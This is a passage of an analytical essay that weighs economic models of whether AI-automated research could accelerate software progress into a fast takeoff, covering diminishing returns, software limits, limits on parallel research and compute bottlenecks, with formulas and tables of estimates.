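A more basic objection is that AI research may become too different from human research for extrapolation to work. *Evidence that would update me towards a software-only fast takeoff* (2026) observes that current rates of progress reveal little about how hard it will be to find ideas that nobody has looked for yet. One reader went further in the comments, suggesting that a takeoff might depend on some mental ability that humanity has hardly been able to increase but AI could, such as learning from far fewer experiments or developing theory fast enough to fit a thousand years of human thought into a short time. Human research would then be as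 poor a guide to AI research as the years before 2020 were to the spread of COVID-19.

The reply in that discussion conceded the point for the later stages of a takeoff. But early on, AI systems may resemble a very large human workforce, especially while humans still manage them. If returns to that kind of labour are too low, the early gains are less likely to build on one another, which makes a takeoff less likely overall.

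The reader answered that a failure to take off at one level of capability rules out takeoff only at that level, because the next system might have the missing ability. But the longer takeoff takes to arrive, the more new hardware companies will have built, and the less the acceleration would come from software alone.

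## The case that returns fall as software nears its limits

Even researchers who expect past returns to hold at first think r will eventually drop below 1. In their August 2025 forecast, Davidson and Houlden modeled r as starting at about 1.2 when AI takes over AI research, then shrinking steadily to zero as software approaches its effective limit.

Tadepalli cites two easy gains that AI developers have already used up, removing duplicated text from web data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Jones's equation allows for rising difficulty through β, but β alone never stops progress. Ord calls this a by-product of the simple power law and notes that more flexible equations easily level off. Software progress must have some limit, since no software will make a pocket calculator think like a top human expert.

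### From 1.4 up to 4 and down to 1.2

Davidson and Houlden want the return to thinking alone, with computing power for experiments held fixed. They assume that research input is L^α × C^(1−α), where L is cognitive labour, C is computing power for experiments and α is the weight on labour. Doubling labour then raises research input by a factor of only 2^α, so the relevant ratio is:

r = αλ / β

Their median values are α = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.25, which give 1.2. But they reach 1.2 separately, by starting from the estimate for computer vision and adjusting it five times.

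| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 1.4 | Fitted to data |
| × 2 | Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 | Judgement between two kinds of study |
| × 1.45 | Post-training and scaffolding add further gains | 4 | Judgement |
| × 0.75 | Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
| × 9/16 | Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design for | 1.7 | Two measurements of image recognition |
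| − 0.5 | Returns fall before AI takes over the research | 1.2 | Assumed straight-line decline |

The factor of 2 for capability is the same c that raised Greenblatt's 0.9 to 1.8. Davidson and Houlden reason that post-training can make AI think faster, which could matter a great deal, but that improvements to an unchanged underlying model may soon run out. Davidson had earlier put the post-training factor between 1 and 2, and 1.45 is near the middle of that range.

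The first downward adjustment to r is also a guess. Growing computing power has let researchers run more and more experiments of any given size, but that increase would stop if hardware were fixed. But the most informative experiments are about as large as the biggest training runs, which have also grown, so laboratories can't run more of these experiments than before. Davidson and Houlden reduce r by a quarter. Given their α of 0.5, this is right only if the effective supply of experiments grew about a third as fast as the number of researchers. If the two grew equally fast, the reduction should be a half, and the final r would be about 0.8.

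Some data support the adjustment for hardware scale. Each new generation of hardware let researchers try algorithms that had not been usable at that scale before, so some past gains were easy ones that would not have been available on fixed hardware. OpenAI's figure for image recognition, a doubling every 16 months, measures progress at a fixed level of performance and so leaves out most of this effect. The estimate of 1.4 rests on a doubling every 9 months, so the correction multiplies it by 9/16. This correction could be too large, because reaching a fixed level of performance takes less hardware each year, and gains might be slightly faster on hardware of constant size. It could also be too small, because Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency may come from a handful of changes that help more at larger scales. Those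 changes would stop producing extra gains once hardware stopped growing.

For the last step, Davidson and Houlden observe that returns diminish faster in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the average field. They put today's software about 10 orders of magnitude from its limit and assume that r falls linearly from 1.7 to zero as software approaches it, or 0.17 for each order of magnitude. Three orders of magnitude of progress by 2030 would lower r by about 0.5. But the rate they cite for training efficiency, about one order of magnitude every two years, gives only about 2.5 orders by then. And in a variant that starts from today's AI, they place the limit about 14 orders of magnitude away, so three orders of progress would lower r by only about 0.36. Either change would leave r close to 1.3. More important, the assumption of a linear decline also affects the value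 of r at the start of the simulation.

The upward and downward steps nearly cancel, so the final r of 1.2 is close to the starting value, but modest changes in the judgements can move it below 1. If the small machine-learning experiments give the right figure for capability, the factor of 2 becomes 1.7 and r is almost exactly 1. Without the post-training step r is about 0.8, and without the discount for experiments it is about 1.6. Davidson and Houlden therefore let r vary from 0.4 to 3.6 in their simulations, with equal probability for equal ratios, which puts about 58% of the probability above 1.

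Davidson and Houlden also run a check that ignores capability gains and counts only how efficiently a given AI runs. Suppose a model can be made half the size with no loss of performance. Running it then takes half as much compute, but training it takes a quarter as much, because a smaller model also needs less training data. A fourfold gain in training efficiency can therefore mean only a twofold gain in running efficiency, so they lower the 1.4 to about 1. Including other ways to improve running efficiency, such as storing a model's numbers less precisely, gives a range of 1 to 2. Tadepalli's later estimate of 1.07, also for efficiency alone, is near the bottom of that range.

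### How the ceiling works

The simulation moves forward one doubling of software at a time. If N is the number of doublings between the starting point and the limit, and r₀ is the starting value of r, then after n doublings:

r = r₀ × (1 − n/N)

length of the next doubling = length of the current one × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

Here p is αλ, or 0.3 at the median. It measures how strongly the pace responds to extra labour when computing power is fixed. At the limit r is zero, so the next doubling would never happen.

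Progress stops accelerating when r falls to 1. If r starts at r₀, this happens after a fraction 1 − 1/r₀ of the doublings between the starting point and the limit. That fraction is one sixth if r starts at 1.2 and seven twelfths if it starts at 2.4, so the accelerating phase lasts three and a half times as many doublings in the second case. If the limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, the median in the model, acceleration ends after training efficiency has improved about 70-fold in the first case and about 2.6 million-fold in the second.

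The starting value of r affects the peak pace even more. Davidson and Houlden count each doubling of training efficiency as about two doublings of software, so 11 orders of magnitude of training efficiency are roughly 73 doublings of software. With p = 0.3, the equations give a peak pace only about a quarter above the starting pace if r starts at 1.2, but roughly 30 times the starting pace if r starts at 2.4.

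On the median assumptions, most of the speed comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback loop adds little. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so a year of software progress at eight times the recent pace counts as four years of AI progress.

### How far away the limit is

Davidson and Houlden estimate the distance to software's limits using the human brain as an intermediate reference point. They estimate that a brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and guess that training the first AI able to do all AI research will take about 10^28. That AI would therefore be four orders of magnitude less efficient at learning than a person, with an uncertainty range of two to six.

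They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people:

| Possible improvement on human learning | Guessed gain |
|---|---|
| More data for a brain of the same size | 10 to 100,000 times |
| A larger share of relevant data | 3 to 10 times |
| Better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Building on what makes some people more able than others | 3 to 10 times |
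| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
| Direct communication between copies | 3 to 10 times |

The largest item rests on a comparison with language models, which learn best from about 20 pieces of data per parameter. A brain has perhaps 10^14 connections but, at one piece of data a second, takes in only about 10^9 in 30 years, so by that standard it is badly undertrained. Brains may follow a different rule, though a short lifespan would explain why evolution never fixed the problem.

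Multiplying the gains together gives an improvement of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude over human learning. Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because 14 seemed extreme and some of the gains may overlap. Adding the gap between AI and people gives a total of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. Effective computing power for AI has recently grown about tenfold a year, so they treat each order of magnitude as a year of AI progress.

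### Results

Davidson and Houlden ran the model many times, drawing the initial speed-up, r, p and the distance to the limit at random from their ranges. The runs gave about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. The chances of fitting the same amounts into four months were about 40% and 10%. They conclude that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times faster than today and might be ten times faster. They think it won't be 30 times faster without a radically new kind of AI, since that would take 30 orders of magnitude of efficiency gains.

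Lukas Finnveden, commenting on the forecast, worked out which assumptions produce these figures. If r were exactly 1, three years of progress in one year would need an initial speed-up of more than six, and the forecast's median speed-up is eight. The limit hardly matters for so little progress, and the built-in decline in r lowers the probability by only 5 to 10 percentage points. Ten years of progress in one year, however, requires a distant limit and an r that stays above 1 for most of the way there. When Finnveden held r constant up to the limit, the chance of this rose from just under 20% to 33%.

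Two variants test other simplifications. One adds the time needed to train each new AI from scratch. If software progress doubles its pace, training runs have to take half as long, which uses up some of the efficiency gains. This slows both the acceleration and the later deceleration, and the probabilities barely change. The other variant lets AI speed up research gradually over five years, and the chance of ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%. It rises because Davidson and Houlden also raised the median starting r to 1.7 and moved the limit further away, to match the earlier starting date. Davidson said in the discussion that the gradual version with unchanged numbers gives slower progress. That would be expected, because weaker AI systems would have found many of the easy improvements by the time full automation arrived.

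### Other shapes of decline

The data don't favor a straight-line decline in r over other patterns. The computer vision record covers four orders of magnitude, so a decline of 0.17 per order of magnitude would have lowered r by about 0.7, but one average growth rate cannot show whether that happened. The decades-long records of chess programs and other mature algorithms offer a better test. Davidson and Houlden say their assumption "could easily be very wrong in either direction". Returns might worsen much sooner, perhaps because many improvements need enormous experiments that fixed hardware can't run, or they might hold until software is within one order of magnitude of its limit.

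The table compares three shapes with the limit 11 orders of magnitude away. In the late decline, r stays constant for ten orders of magnitude and then falls linearly to zero over the last one. In the early decline, r halves with every two orders of magnitude, so it is close to zero when software reaches the limit.

| Shape of decline | Gain before r falls to 1, starting at 1.2 | Gain before r falls to 1, starting at 2.4 |
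|---|---|---|
| Late and sudden | 10.2 orders of magnitude | 10.6 orders of magnitude |
| Straight line | 1.8 orders of magnitude | 6.4 orders of magnitude |
| Early and steep | 0.5 orders of magnitude | 2.5 orders of magnitude |

If r declines late, how long acceleration lasts depends on the distance to the limit and hardly at all on the exact value of r, as long as r is above 1. If r declines early, the distance to the limit barely matters, and acceleration ends after a gain of about threefold if r starts at 1.2 or about 300-fold if it starts at 2.4.

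Davidson has said that the straight line may overestimate returns when r starts high. If r were 4 and the limit 15 orders of magnitude away, the model would keep r above 1 for more than 11 of them, yet Davidson sees a good chance that it would fall below 1 after only a few. Another commenter leaned toward the opposite view, that returns would worsen mainly near the limit, and cited the history of computer chips but offered no detailed evidence. That history is hard to apply because nobody knows how far the chip industry is from its own limit.

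The cause of the slowdown should affect its shape. Ord lists several ceilings that progress could reach well before the limits of intelligence. The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible AI on the same hardware. There may be no data for learning some skills, such as those that people can't easily put into words. And a flaw in the AI that starts the ascent may cause it to stall. Chan and colleagues report that the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of AI progress beyond 2028, though AI systems can generate some of their own training data in subjects like mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers.

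Ord represents such a slowdown by subtracting a second term from the equation for progress:

rate of change of A = f(A) − g(A)

The function f describes the feedback loop, and g is a drag that is negligible at first but overtakes f at some level of A, where progress stops. The drag could come from running out of improvements or from the difficulty of managing an increasingly large and complex system. In the second case, progress could stop far from any optimum. If g is tiny today, current measurements provide almost no information about it. Ord concludes that without strong assumptions about the functional form, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. A measured r above 1 is still evidence for an explosion, but whether r has been rising or falling also matters.

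### Is the range for the limit too narrow?

Finnveden also questioned the cut from 14 orders of magnitude to 10 for gains beyond human learning. The limit is supposed to describe what is possible with arbitrarily advanced technology, and the cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005 alone. Davidson replied that transistors started out much worse than anything evolution had produced. Davidson roughly estimates that the brain's energy efficiency is only about six orders of magnitude below Landauer's limit, the least energy that ordinary computation can use. But this estimate is about hardware, so it gives little guidance on how much better a learning algorithm could be.

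Software gains this large have no historical precedent. The largest that Davidson and Houlden cite is a hundredfold fall over three years in the computing power needed to match GPT-2. Finnveden replied that such figures measure how little computing power developers need to reproduce an old level of performance, whereas the limit concerns how much better an AI they could train with the same computing power. There may be far more room for the second kind of improvement, because an AI of a given ability can't be made smaller indefinitely. Davidson agreed that this weakens the argument from history.

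Davidson then raised the top of the range for gains beyond human learning from 10 to 16 orders of magnitude and reran the model. Uncertainty about this limit matters mostly for the extreme outcomes. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years in one year rose by about 10 percentage points. The chance of 15 years of progress within four months went from almost zero to about 10%.

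Another reader objected that the exercise looks more rigorous than its inputs allow. The reader asked, for example, why a better learning algorithm should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or three million, since known physical laws hardly constrain the answer. The reader added that many people would see the simulations and assume that solid evidence lay behind them.

Davidson conceded much of this. The ranges are guesses by people with relevant expertise, the true uncertainty is probably wider than the model's, and the published version now carries stronger warnings. Davidson defended the model by noting that its core is four lines of code, and that writing it down lets critics change a number and see the result, as Finnveden had done. That is a good reason to publish the model, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the limit. The 20% figure depends heavily on the limit,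 so it deserves less trust than the 60% figure, which depends more on r and the initial speed-up.

### Doubts about more than one order of magnitude

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett think a shortage of computing power for experiments would end the gains much sooner, regardless of how far software is from its limits. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, they argue that progress requires both thinking and experimental data, and that more of one can only partly make up for a lack of the other. A loop running on fixed hardware would soon produce more ideas than it could test.

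How soon returns fall depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily labour can replace computing power. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of 1, so labour's weight α stays at 0.5 however abundant labour becomes. Erdil and Barnett know of no good estimate for AI research, but they cite an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. They say that at 0.7 the loop would fizzle out after less than one order of magnitude of efficiency gains.

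Putting 0.7 into Davidson and Houlden's model shows why. If α starts at 0.5 and labour grows k-fold while computing power stays fixed, then:

α = k^(−0.43) / (1 + k^(−0.43))

When labour has grown 2.2-fold, α has fallen to 0.42. The median λ/β is 2.4, so r is then 2.4 × 0.42, or about 1, and acceleration ends. If r starts at 2.4 instead of 1.2, acceleration lasts until labour has grown about 22-fold. Returns fall early and steeply here, as they do in the table, but more computing power would raise them again, which it could not do if software were near its limit.

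Erdil and Barnett support their view with two observations. Of the software fields they compare, AI has had the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. And decades of automating parts of research, from programming libraries to laboratory equipment, have not led to explosive scientific progress. Neither observation is strong evidence about the elasticity. Two quantities can grow together without one limiting the other, and partial automation leaves people to do the remaining work. Manufacturing is also a distant comparison, since a factory worker can't redesign a machine to need less capital the way a researcher can sometimes design a smaller experiment.

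Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is poor and doesn't rule out an elasticity of substitution of 1 or more in AI research. Erdil and Barnett still treat an explosion driven by software alone as unlikely by default, because inputs in other parts of the economy often can't replace each other easily. Davidson and Houlden's forecast of several orders of magnitude depends on inputs replacing each other more easily in AI research.

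## The case that research can absorb only so much effort at once

Progress could also stop responding to extra effort because a research project can keep only so many people or AI agents usefully busy at once. Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, made this argument in July 2026 in a report and an accompanying paper, *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. The argument applies even if software is far from its limits and many good ideas remain to be found.

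### Why λ cannot stay constant at every scale

A company that doubles its workers, machines and land can at least double its output by doing the same thing twice. But a laboratory gains almost nothing by repeating the same research, because a second copy of a blueprint contains nothing new. Extra researchers help only if they can split the work into different tasks, do those tasks at the same time and combine the results.

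With a constant λ, Jones's equation allows for some duplicated effort, but each doubling of research input speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell gives the counterexample of trying to double a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Yet with λ at 0.6, Jones's equation implies that about 74 million times as many engineers could make a year's progress in ten minutes.

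Better tools would let the factory use more engineers. With an accurate simulator of the production line, for example, they could test many changes at once. The limit therefore depends on the tools available, and it can rise as the tools improve.

### The scarcer of two inputs

Trammell calls the means of dividing, coordinating and recombining research "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, which let a project use more computing power at once by coordinating many AI agents. In Trammell's model, useful effort is whichever is smaller, the raw research input or the amount that this technology can handle. Jones's equation then becomes:

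growth rate of A = θ × min(R, P)^λ × A^(−β)

P is the parallelization limit, the most research effort that a field can use productively at one time with its present tools, and "min" means the smaller of two quantities. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and tools that would let up to 10,000 work productively. If λ is 0.6, expanding to 10,000 researchers makes progress about four times as fast. Expanding to a million adds no further speed-up, whereas the original equation predicts progress 63 times as fast as with 1,000.

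A real limit would probably set in gradually. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mostly uses a constant λ of 3/4, but it also describes an alternative, which it credits to Trammell. A growing workforce first divides up the work that is easiest to divide, so each further increase helps less. This alternative assumes that technology grows at a rate proportional to the logarithm of the number of researchers, and that ideas do not get harder to find. Going from 1,000 researchers to a million then only doubles the pace of progress, compared with a 178-fold increase if λ stays at 3/4.

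### Three cases

Once AI does the research, better software increases R, so the outcome depends on whether P keeps up. Trammell distinguishes three cases:

1. If the limit rises at least as fast as research input, it never gets in the way, and the usual forecast stands.
2. If it rises more slowly than research input but faster than the technological frontier, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
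3. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

How fast the limit has to rise depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that P grows in proportion to A^φ, so that φ (phi) is the number of times the limit doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. When the limit is the scarcer input, Jones's equation gives:

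growth rate of A ∝ A^(φλ − β)

Progress accelerates if φ is greater than β/λ, which is 1/r. The table uses λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, so r is 1.2.

| Rise in the limit for each doubling of software efficiency | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Length after ten doublings compared with the first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold or more | 93% | 50% | Same acceleration as with no limit |
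| 1.87-fold | 97% | 76% | Slower acceleration |
| 1.78-fold | 100% | 100% | Steady exponential growth |
| 1.41-fold | 115% | 400% | Slowdown |

If r is only 1.2, φ has to be above 0.83, so the limit must rise almost as fast as software efficiency. If r is 2, φ only has to be above 0.5. A slowly rising limit therefore matters less when r is high.

Past estimates of r still matter in this model. If r is below 1, the loop slows down with or without a limit. If r is above 1, forecasters also need to know φ, which Trammell says researchers have barely studied.

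### Why past data would not reveal the limit

If raw effort (R) was always below the limit on how much effort research could absorb (P), then min(R, P) was equal to R throughout the period, and P had no effect on the data. The data would be the same whether the limit were twice the present workforce or a million times as large.

Trammell thinks this is roughly what happened, and that parallelization technology usually improved fast enough for a shortage of researchers to matter more than the limit. Employers' hiring decisions may also have hidden the limit. A laboratory has no reason to pay people who would add nothing, so it would tend to stop hiring before reaching the limit, even if the limit was close. Automation changes this because the number of AI researchers could grow by a factor of thousands before anyone improves the tools for coordinating them.

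A field could still have been approaching its limit gradually, in which case λ would have fallen over time. The AI estimates barely constrain λ, so they could not be used to detect such a fall. Trammell suggests measuring the limit directly by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem and the same amount of time.

### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Trammell gives two reasons why AI research can absorb only so much effort at once. One is serial depth, the number of steps that must happen one after another. A training run adjusts a network repeatedly, and each adjustment starts from the result of the last. More chips let a laboratory run more experiments side by side, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips.

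Researchers cannot run every possible experiment at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters (the numbers it learns in training) could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that just storing them would take a structure too large for light to cross in the age of the universe.

Researchers choose each experiment based on earlier results. *Predictable Swarm Scaling* (Chai, 2026) represents a task, such as the search for a good training recipe, as a network of steps, each of which can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. Extra agents can work only on steps that are ready. If a project needs 20 successive rounds of experiments and each round takes a week, it takes 20 weeks with any number of agents.

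Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows how much this matters. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies it to science. If a fraction f of the work becomes S times faster and the rest does not change, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

By Amdahl's law, speeding up 40% of a job 90-fold makes the whole job only about 65% faster. In Davidson and Houlden's scenario, labour rises 900-fold and their median speed-up is eightfold. Amdahl's law also gives an eightfold speed-up if about 12% of the work cannot be sped up and the rest is sped up 900-fold.

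The formula treats that share as fixed, but researchers can sometimes reduce it. A laboratory with enough spare capacity could run follow-up experiments for every likely outcome before the first results are in. The number of experiments needed rises quickly with the number of rounds run at once. If each experiment has three possible outcomes, running three rounds at once takes 13 experiments instead of three, and running ten rounds at once takes about 29,500 instead of ten. The time saved therefore grows only with the logarithm of the effort, much as in the softer version of Trammell's limit.

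A researcher who thinks 30 times faster finishes a long chain of reasoning 30 times sooner, though a training run takes as long as before. Extra researchers working in parallel may not be able to speed up that reasoning as much. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) points out that studies of AI often count computation as a single number, treating parallel and sequential computation as interchangeable, although theoretical work suggests that some problems need steps done in sequence.

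### Coordinating a million researchers

The other reason for a limit is that researchers have to coordinate. A million AI researchers outperform a thousand only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine those results.

Current agents can be bad at combining what each of them knows. *Why one AI is better than four* (Azhar and Warren, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic asked four agents to reach a joint decision. The evidence that all four shared favored the wrong option, and only one or a few of them had the facts that favored the right one. After discussion, groups from most model families chose correctly in 17–36% of runs, while a single agent with all the evidence was right nearly every time. The test was designed to mislead groups, so it does not show how often they fail in ordinary research. Groups using Anthropic's Mythos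 5 model were right about 85% of the time, so better models may overcome much of the problem.

Trammell also expects AI researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, share code and experiment records, and skip years of education. The switch from human to AI researchers could therefore raise the limit a great deal at once. But Chan and colleagues' central estimate of the AI workforce is 20 million, compared with thousands of human researchers today, so the limit would have to rise several thousandfold for research to make full use of the first generation, and then keep rising.

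The advantage of being identical may also fade as copies specialise. In the online discussion *we are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, one participant argued that copies of a model should work together well because any further training of one can be applied to all. Another replied that training a model for one task slightly worsens its performance on others, so developers probably cannot merge a million separately trained specialists into one model with all their skills.

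Identical researchers may also have the same blind spots. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. A participant in another discussion, *rebooting the singularity*, similarly argued that AI clones lack the new ideas and training that each human hire brings. The reply was that copies would work on different tasks rather than repeatedly attempting the same one. That answers the objection for routine work, but not for choosing which ideas to pursue, where copies with the same biases could all overlook the same possibility. Trammell expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

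### How fast the limit is rising

Developers are getting better at organising groups of agents. In an experiment described in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026), the coding company Cursor had older and newer groups of agents build SQLite, a widely used database program, from scratch. The newer groups, which were better coordinated, produced work of similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

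AI can learn some of this coordination itself. In February 2026, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot described a system in which a trained "orchestrator" model divides a task among other agents. Doubleword's *The swarm that designs itself* reports that the system finished 4.5 times faster than a single agent and raised the score on a test of online research from 60.6 to 78.4. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) concluded that AI can learn to organise work, though he had expected that people would need to design these groups carefully, much as they would build a company.

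These results suggest that φ could be substantial, but they do not give its value. Cutting the cost of a task is different from raising the number of agents that can usefully work on it. Rebuilding a known program is also probably easier to divide than research, because the developers know in advance what the program should do.

### Ways around the limit

The limit applies to the number of researchers working at once, so it matters less if AI researchers become better instead of more numerous. Each one could develop "research taste", the ability to pick promising experiments, much faster than people can. It would then waste fewer experiments and wait for results less often. AI researchers would presumably also not leave to found competing companies, which Trammell notes would speed up progress tremendously in some economic models.

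Automation could also remove bottlenecks as it spreads. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model several research sectors that improve one another's technology, while rising output funds more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, complete automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks do not prevent a singularity if AI takes over tasks quickly enough.

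This suggests that the limit on parallel work will rise faster if automated research improves simulators, chips and coordination tools along with AI software than if all the effort goes into software. It does not settle the dispute with Trammell, who says that no earlier growth model included such a limit.

### Do large groups of agents solve harder problems?

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that swarms, or groups of AI agents, are good for speed but do much less for intelligence, meaning the ability to solve harder problems. In experiments with swarms, the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly as the number of agents grows, and may stop altogether. Naam therefore doubts that even billions of copies of today's models could make repeated breakthroughs without a major advance in how agents divide up problems, but says there is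 less data than one would like.

Naam compares these results with the assumptions in models that predict an intelligence explosion, first at 100 agents and then at a billion. On every curve, one unit is the gain from going from one agent to ten. If gains follow a power law with λ = 0.6, 100 agents give about five units and a billion give about 84,000. If gains are logarithmic, 100 agents give two units and a billion give nine. The gap between the curves is therefore modest at 100 agents, and almost all of the gap at a billion comes from the choice of curve.

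The difference between speed and intelligence also matters less for Jones's equation than it first seems, because agents that solve the same research problems sooner speed up progress, which is what λ measures. Naam's objection is strongest if further progress depends on ideas that no single agent could reach, however long it worked.

Ord's *Swarm Scaling* gives a more favourable estimate. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 475* that a group of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to perform equally well. Each agent therefore used half as many tokens as the single agent, so the group could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that using ten times as many agents is equivalent to giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, which implies a λ between about 0.5 and 0.7. Ord had hoped for a lower value because it would make an intelligence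 explosion less likely.

This range includes Davidson and Houlden's 0.6. But the range comes from comparing swarms with longer thinking by one agent rather than from measuring research progress, and λ could still fall in groups of thousands or millions of agents. Even if it doesn't, the range is too wide to show whether the feedback loop would speed up or slow down, because with β at 0.5 it gives an r between about 0.95 and 1.4.

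Swarms may do better on very long projects. Ord notes that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, has a context window of about a million tokens. Beyond that, it has to work from a compressed summary of its earlier thinking, so a single agent probably gains less from thinking longer. But agents in a swarm also have to rely on summaries of each other's work, and Ord finds it hard to say how much advantage remains.

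The introduction to Naam's article mentions OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous and very hard question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people attribute the solution to a swarm of about 10,000 agents, though credit for the method is disputed. This one success doesn't show how much the last 9,000 agents contributed, but it weakens the argument that swarms only do easy work faster. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls it a strong assumption that even millions of artificial researchers would have a negligible effect on progress. Trammell's model doesn't require that assumption, because a workforce held at its limit could still make progress much faster than people do today.

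## The case that fixed computing power makes the gains fade early

Erdil and Barnett expect fixed hardware to end the gains early because even if a million AI researchers could all stay busy, they would need computers to test their ideas. Two inputs are complements if more of one is worth little without more of the other, and substitutes if either can largely replace the other. If labour and computing power are complements in AI research, returns to extra AI labour fall as labour outgrows the computing power for experiments, even if plenty of good ideas remain.

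### Why past growth hides the problem

Economists usually describe this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [α × L^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α) × C^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As before, L is labour, C is computing power for experiments and α is the weight on labour, while σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. At σ = 1, the formula becomes L^α × C^(1−α), the version Davidson and Houlden use.

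If L and C both double, R doubles at any value of σ, so we can learn almost nothing about σ from years in which staff and computing power grew together. In the OpenAI figures that Ho and Whitfill use, computing power grew somewhat faster than staff, and the amount per researcher rose about 1.6-fold a year. Automation would lower that ratio, and by a much larger factor. If labour rose 900-fold on fixed hardware, each researcher would have a 900th of the computing power.

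Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when progress accelerates if AI does the research on fixed hardware, so that L rises with A while C stays the same. In the notation of Jones's equation, their conditions are:

| Elasticity of substitution | Research input as labour multiplies | Condition for acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Eventually grows in proportion to labour | λ > β, so r is above 1 |
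| Exactly 1 | Grows in proportion to L^α | αλ > β |
| Below 1 | Levels off at a ceiling set by computing power | β < 0, so improvements get easier to find |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition fairly implausible, because a human research staff of constant size could then set off an explosion without AI. But an elasticity below 1 doesn't always stop progress quickly. If labour starts with a weight of one half, the ceiling on research input is about 5 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.7, and roughly 300 times at 0.89.

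### What laboratories bought as prices changed

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories responded to prices. If a laboratory minimizes its costs, σ is the percentage by which it increases computing power per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

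The first version of the model uses raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes labour and computing power easy substitutes. The second assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the laboratory's largest training runs. It replaces C with the number of such experiments a laboratory can run, which is proportional to its research computing power divided by its training computing power. The estimate is then −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

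The two versions lead to opposite conclusions from the same purchases because they use different prices. One uses the price of a unit of computation, which fell sharply relative to wages. Laboratories bought so much more computation that its share of their spending rose, as one would expect if it were a substitute for researchers. The other uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment, which rose relative to wages because training runs grew faster than computation got cheaper. By this measure, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on the input whose price was rising, which suggests that they couldn't replace it with more researchers.

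Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different data and methods (standard errors in brackets):

| Test | Raw computing power | Frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different method for computing prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
| Local wages used to correct for bias | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

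They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but calculating the price of computing power differently moves the first estimate from well above 1 to slightly below 1.

The second column has a more serious problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing power, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't matter, but keeping it constant means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes, so the regression can't measure how laboratories respond to changes in that number. In effect, it tests only whether headcount moved with relative prices, after allowing for the size of training runs.

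Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu themselves, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They also cite a later estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three. The two sources may, however, distinguish research from training differently.

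The disagreement is about whether useful experiments have to grow with the largest models. If they do, better software doesn't relieve the shortage of computing power. A more efficient training method lets a laboratory do more with its research computers, but it also improves the best model the laboratory can train, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it can run stays the same.

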